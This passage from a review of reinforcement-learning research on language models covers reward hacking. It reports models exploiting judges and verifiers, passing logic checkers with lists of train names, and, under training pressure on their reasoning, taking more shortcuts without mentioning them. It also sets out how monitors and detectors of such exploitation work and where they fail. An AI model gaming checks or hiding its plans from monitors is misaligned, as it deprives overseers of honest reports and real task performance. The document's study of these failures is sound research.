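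| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 292.6 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction, a quarter audited | 72.0 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The projection mattered less than the audits. Moving directly against ĥ gave 98.4% correct responses with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of that auditing, though correctness rose more slowly early in training. GRPO amplified a hack that the model had already learned from its demonstrations, so the results provide little evidence about how often a model would discover one by itself.

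A program supplied the labels here at almost no cost. In a GRPO step with 1,024 responses, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would take up to 256 labels. Min and colleagues paid $4 to have people check one biography, and at that price the labels would cost up to about $1,000 per step. Auditing a smaller share might be enough, but a quarter was the lowest that Moya and colleagues tested on the language model.

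The number of true labels that training needs probably depends on the type of verifier error. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact verifier on every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had stopped improving too early, but only slowed the collapse caused by "python". Using it on every second step prevented that collapse.

### Learning only from failures

Some checks are reliable in only one direction. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still have a bug that the test doesn't expose. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability and measured it for responses by Qwen3-4B.

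| Problems and check | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accepted responses that were wrong | Wrong responses that the check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic, format and basic constraints | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench, the model looks for its own errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

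In the first two rows, the tests caught nearly the same share of wrong programs, but an accepted program was much more likely to be wrong on TACO than on LiveCodeBench. This is because the model rarely succeeded on TACO. The figures imply that it solved only about 6% of TACO problems per attempt, compared with 26% on LiveCodeBench.

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, makes rejected responses less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. For a rejected response y to a prompt x, the loss is

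$$L(y) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta}\big), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

where π_θ is the policy, π_ref is the reference copy and β controls how sharply the loss levels off. The push against a response fades once the policy is much less likely than the reference copy to write it. The method adds up these losses over a group of G responses and weights them by the share that passed:

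$$L_{NOPO} = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,r_i=0} L(y_i)$$

where c is the number of accepted responses. If four of 16 pass, the method pushes down the other 12 at a quarter of full strength. If none pass, it does nothing, because the failures show what to avoid but not what to write instead.

Xu and colleagues mainly report pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Averaged over the five sets of problems, it was 46.9% for Qwen3-4B before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. The gains carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, the model's pass@16 on CodeForces was 32.1% with NOPO and 24.6% with GRPO.

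The choice of measure favors NOPO, as the CodeContests results for Qwen3-4B show.

| Training | Correct in one attempt | At least one correct in 16 | At least one correct in 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04% | 41.18% | 51.05% |
| GRPO | 37.23% | 43.75% | 48.54% |
| NOPO | 26.87% | 50.47% | 66.95% |

GRPO was much better for a user who sees one answer, even though a fifth of the programs accepted before training were wrong. NOPO loses most of this gain but keeps a wider range of solutions. That range helps only if something can pick out the correct program, which the public tests can't do reliably.

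NOPO also needs a check that catches many failures. On OlympiadBench, where the model's own review rejected few wrong solutions, NOPO beat GRPO by less than a point with Qwen3-4B and fell slightly behind it with Qwen3-8B. Because NOPO never directly lowers the probability of an accepted response, it has no direct way to remove a hack that always passes the check.

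## How trained models exploit verifiers, and what reduces it

A policy's reward rises both when the policy improves and when it learns to trigger the verifier's errors. Telling these cases apart requires a second measurement that is not used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their rubric experiments around such a measurement.

### A panel that checks the training judge

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical questions and, separately, on science questions, using a rubric for each question. In each subject, one run used rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used rewards from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the policy's responses to 300 test questions. The panel's verdicts did not affect training.

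The researchers looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{c\in \mathcal{C}_{new}} w_c\,\rho_c}{\sum_{c\in \mathcal{C}_{new}} w_c}$$

Here C_new is the set of criteria newly credited at a checkpoint, w_c is the weight of criterion c, and ρ_c is 1 if the whole panel rejects c and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. The estimate is cautious because a criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as rejected.

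| Run | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, before training | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Medicine, strong judge | 4.8% | stayed at 15–21% | 2.8 times |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | stayed at 19–28% | 1.6 times |

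Some of this exploitation rate would exist without any learning, because the policy writes a new response at each checkpoint and the judge will credit some criteria by chance. The rate can also rise because fewer real gains remain, so interpreting it requires the panel's score as well. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

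HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors, provided an independent check. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. (The paper reports that 25% of the gain was lost, but the scores in its table imply about 19%.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Training against the weak judge was still better than no training on this test, but more than half of the run came after the score had peaked.

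A stronger judge clearly reduces exploitation, but it's harder to say how much remains. On about 3,200 human expert verdicts in each subject, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, was 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Requiring all three panel members to agree brought no improvement. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes rather than the judge's.

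The panel is fairly cheap to run because it grades only a sample of responses. The training judge assessed about a million responses, 16 for each of 12,519 medical questions over five passes. The panel needed roughly 18,000 calls, if each call covers a whole rubric, as the grading prompt allows. Each call to a frontier model costs more, but a developer who can't afford to use one as the training judge may still be able to afford one as a check.

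### Where the judges gave credit wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why each of 53,447 criteria was wrongly credited, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here are invented, except for the criterion in the third.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires both the benefits and the risks of a treatment. The response gives only the benefits, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
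- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The criterion requires a warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. The response only recommends asking a doctor, and the judge infers the warning.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The criterion requires the fact that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The response mentions that blood changes in pregnancy, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the right fact.

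The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of applying a rubric rather than from one model's weaknesses. But GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so the way it interprets rubrics may have shaped both the list of errors and the explanations.

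Better instructions may not be enough to prevent the first type of error. The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, yet 32.9% of all the errors came from accepting a criterion with a single part missing. Splitting compound criteria into separate items would give the judge fewer chances to make this mistake, but it wouldn't help with the other two types, since even a single fact can be implied or loosely matched.

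### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues' second finding is that a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse responses. This explains the reversal described earlier, in which the panel mostly preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge when the panel had the rubric, but mostly preferred the original model when it didn't. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

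| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model had learned to include more of what the rubrics listed. It met 60.4% of the safety-disclaimer criteria, up from 25.6%, the largest gain for any type of criterion. However, it met only 53.0% of the criteria on things to avoid, down from 59.4%. Its responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The extra material rarely lowered its reward, much as true but irrelevant filler raised factuality rewards.

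The ratings probably overstate the loss of accuracy. The panel's instructions for judging without a rubric tied the score for factual correctness to the number of false claims, so a response twice as long gets a lower score even if the same share of its claims is false. The panel was also instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. As the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its responses to the same question contained more false claims (a correlation of +0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). Readers may well share the panel's preference for short answers, but the researchers compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, not on overall preferences.

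A stronger judge helped here too. In medicine, training lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

A panel that applies the training rubric can't detect this problem, because it overlooks whatever the rubric omits. HealthBench partly shares this weakness, since it also scores responses with rubrics. The policy trained with the strong judge scored much higher on HealthBench than the original model. But when the panel rated the answers without the rubrics, the overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. Evaluating a rubric-trained policy therefore requires two comparisons, one using better judges with the same rubric and one using no rubric.

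The obvious fix is to give more weight to what a response should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues leave that to future work, and they have only correlational evidence that the rubric's balance caused the decline. The FORK reward, which weights precision and recall equally, is better evidence that this kind of fix can work.

### A signal for when to stop training

Stopping before exploitation takes over requires knowing when the real gains have ended. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs the rubrics but no outside judge. They put the rubric C into the policy's prompt, sample ten responses to each question x, and measure how likely the policy is to write the same responses without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

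$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(o_j\mid x)-\ell(o_j\mid x, C)\big]$$

where o_j is one of the n sampled responses and ℓ is its average log-probability per token. If ℓ averages −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, Δ is −0.3. As the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, Δ moves toward zero.

In the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving in mid-training, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end. The method depends on the policy writing good responses when given the rubric, which the policy did. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored those responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, at least twice as high as responses written without the rubric.

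However, the benefit was small. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the peak of Δ gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's, while choosing a checkpoint by the training judge's score gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. Δ also does not detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures progress toward responses written to satisfy that rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, Δ kept improving to the end even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

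### Passing a logic checker without finding the rule

Exact programs also leave some things unchecked. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car", and write it in a formal language. An ordinary checker runs the rule on the given trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

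To catch this, the researchers ran each answer a second time on the same puzzle with all the trains and cars renamed. A real rule about colors still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The altered databases in *EnvLunch* caught hard-coded results in a similar way. The table shows results for some of the models, each tested on 1,000 puzzles.

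| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Most shortcuts occurred on the harder puzzles. Some were plain lists, while others were lists written to look like rules but which tested for particular cars by name. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts but also far more real solutions.

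Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the models without it took any. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR also took none, GPT-5 took only four, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Stronger evidence is that OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training as OLMo-3, took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 took none.

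Their training experiment is firmer evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the strict checker, which renames the trains. With the ordinary checker as the reward, the model's scores on the two checkers separated around step 250, and by step 500 its ordinary score was about 3.5 points higher, out of a maximum of 10. With the strict checker as the reward, the difference stayed near zero. Fixing the verifier removed the incentive to exploit it, but this was possible because the researchers knew that a list of names fails when the trains are renamed. Nobody has an equivalent test for a biography or a piece of advice.

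*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Predicting which flaw training will find

Developers can look for a judge's flaws before training, but a long list of flaws doesn't tell them which ones matter. A flaw can affect GRPO only if the policy sometimes writes a response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates:

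$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure, N × p̂ × FPR, is the expected number of responses per training step that fit the pattern and that the judge wrongly rewards. N is the number of responses per step, p̂ is the share of the starting policy's responses that fit the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Suppose N is 256. A pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The first should come to dominate the policy's responses earlier, even though the judge is much more likely to accept the second when it appears.

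The researchers tested this with 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as bare symbols, gibberish and unsupported claims of correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems against seven judges that compare answers with a reference. The model almost never writes such empty answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data containing varying amounts of them.

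A pattern took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which made up at most 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs in which the pattern with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower frequency than the other. The pattern with higher exposure took over first in all six runs.

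A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, the one fine-tuned to compare answers was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. A third judge, xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

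Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so a wrongly accepted response had a larger advantage within its group on hard problems (1.7 to 2.0) than on easy ones (0.7 to 0.8). Training also reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. This explains the one failed prediction in four runs where the researchers blocked a pattern in advance. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely above its overall acceptance rate of 26%, and the policy learned another pattern instead.

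Blocking one pattern at a time achieved little. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had become dominant in an earlier run, another became dominant only 10 to 20 steps later than the first had. Even without blocking, a second pattern sometimes replaced the dominant one. Exposure measured before training does not predict these later changes.

This is a more useful test before training than accuracy on stored responses, and measuring the frequencies took only 4,000 responses, about 5% of what one training run generates. But it covers only patterns that someone has already thought of, and a larger policy might discover others. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns in a small model to see any exploitation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

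### Detecting exploitation from the training log

Since tests before training will miss some flaws, developers also need to notice exploitation while it is happening. To measure how well a detector does this, someone has to know when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from June, arranged this by planting a known bias in the reward:

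$$r = r_{clean} + \alpha\, b$$

Here r_clean is an ordinary judge's rubric score, b is 1 if a second judge finds a certain feature in the response and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. Qwen3-4B was trained with each feature on two datasets, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

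Exploitation could leave the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean reward, and 36.1 when the reward also favored self-praise. How soon exploitation began depended on how common the favored feature already was in good responses compared with poor ones. Blessing phrases in medical answers were about equally common in both, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was much less common in good responses, and the policy began exploiting it only after step 450 on both datasets.

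The detector is a language model agent that reads the log of training steps, prompts, responses, scores and rubrics. It has no information about the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, runs code to count the suspected feature, and narrows down the step at which the feature began to spread. The best version found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Its worst estimate was 82 steps late, in a run where the feature spread so slowly that reasonable definitions of the start place it anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

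General coding agents also detected exploitation in every run, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed exploitation in three of the six runs, and giving one of them the scores did not help. Self-praise in a single response may look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when nearly all later responses contain it.

These results are promising for a method that needs no second judge, but the test was fairly easy. Each run had one bias, which added a fixed bonus, while real judges have many overlapping biases. The agent found exploitation in all six runs, but all six contained it, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also doesn't fix what it finds, so a developer would still have to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the rubric or the judge. If the policy then finds the next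 flaw as quickly as it did in the blocking experiment, the search would have to start again.

### What happens when the reward reads the reasoning

Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they are about to take a shortcut. A judge could read this reasoning and lower the reward when it finds such a plan. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, gives figures on the effect of training on the chain of thought, measured in a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

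During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking terms would then mostly mean that the model described its shortcuts more briefly or in milder words. A monitor that searches for those terms would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

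In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. Training pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the difference between the runs, although two runs aren't enough to rule out other causes.

The same pressure can arise in any reward whose judge reads the chain of thought, even if nobody intends to score it. If the judge sees the policy planning to satisfy the rubric with a shortcut, it may mark the response down, and GRPO then makes both the shortcut and the openly stated plan less likely. It may be easier for the policy to stop stating the plan than to stop taking the shortcut. The simplest precaution is to remove the reasoning before the response reaches the judge, but in mathematics and programming the reasoning often helped a judge find the faulty step. When the user asked for the steps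 themselves, as in a proof, the judge has to read them, but it doesn't need the private reasoning that came before.

Penalizing recorded actions, as the Qwen team's monitor for coding agents did, carries less of this risk. A policy can avoid that penalty by using a shortcut the monitor doesn't recognize, but not just by describing the same action differently. Developers can then read the reasoning as separate evidence, without training on it.

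Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward may not keep it informative forever. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought, and that some changes to architecture and pretraining let models reason better without writing anything down. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.
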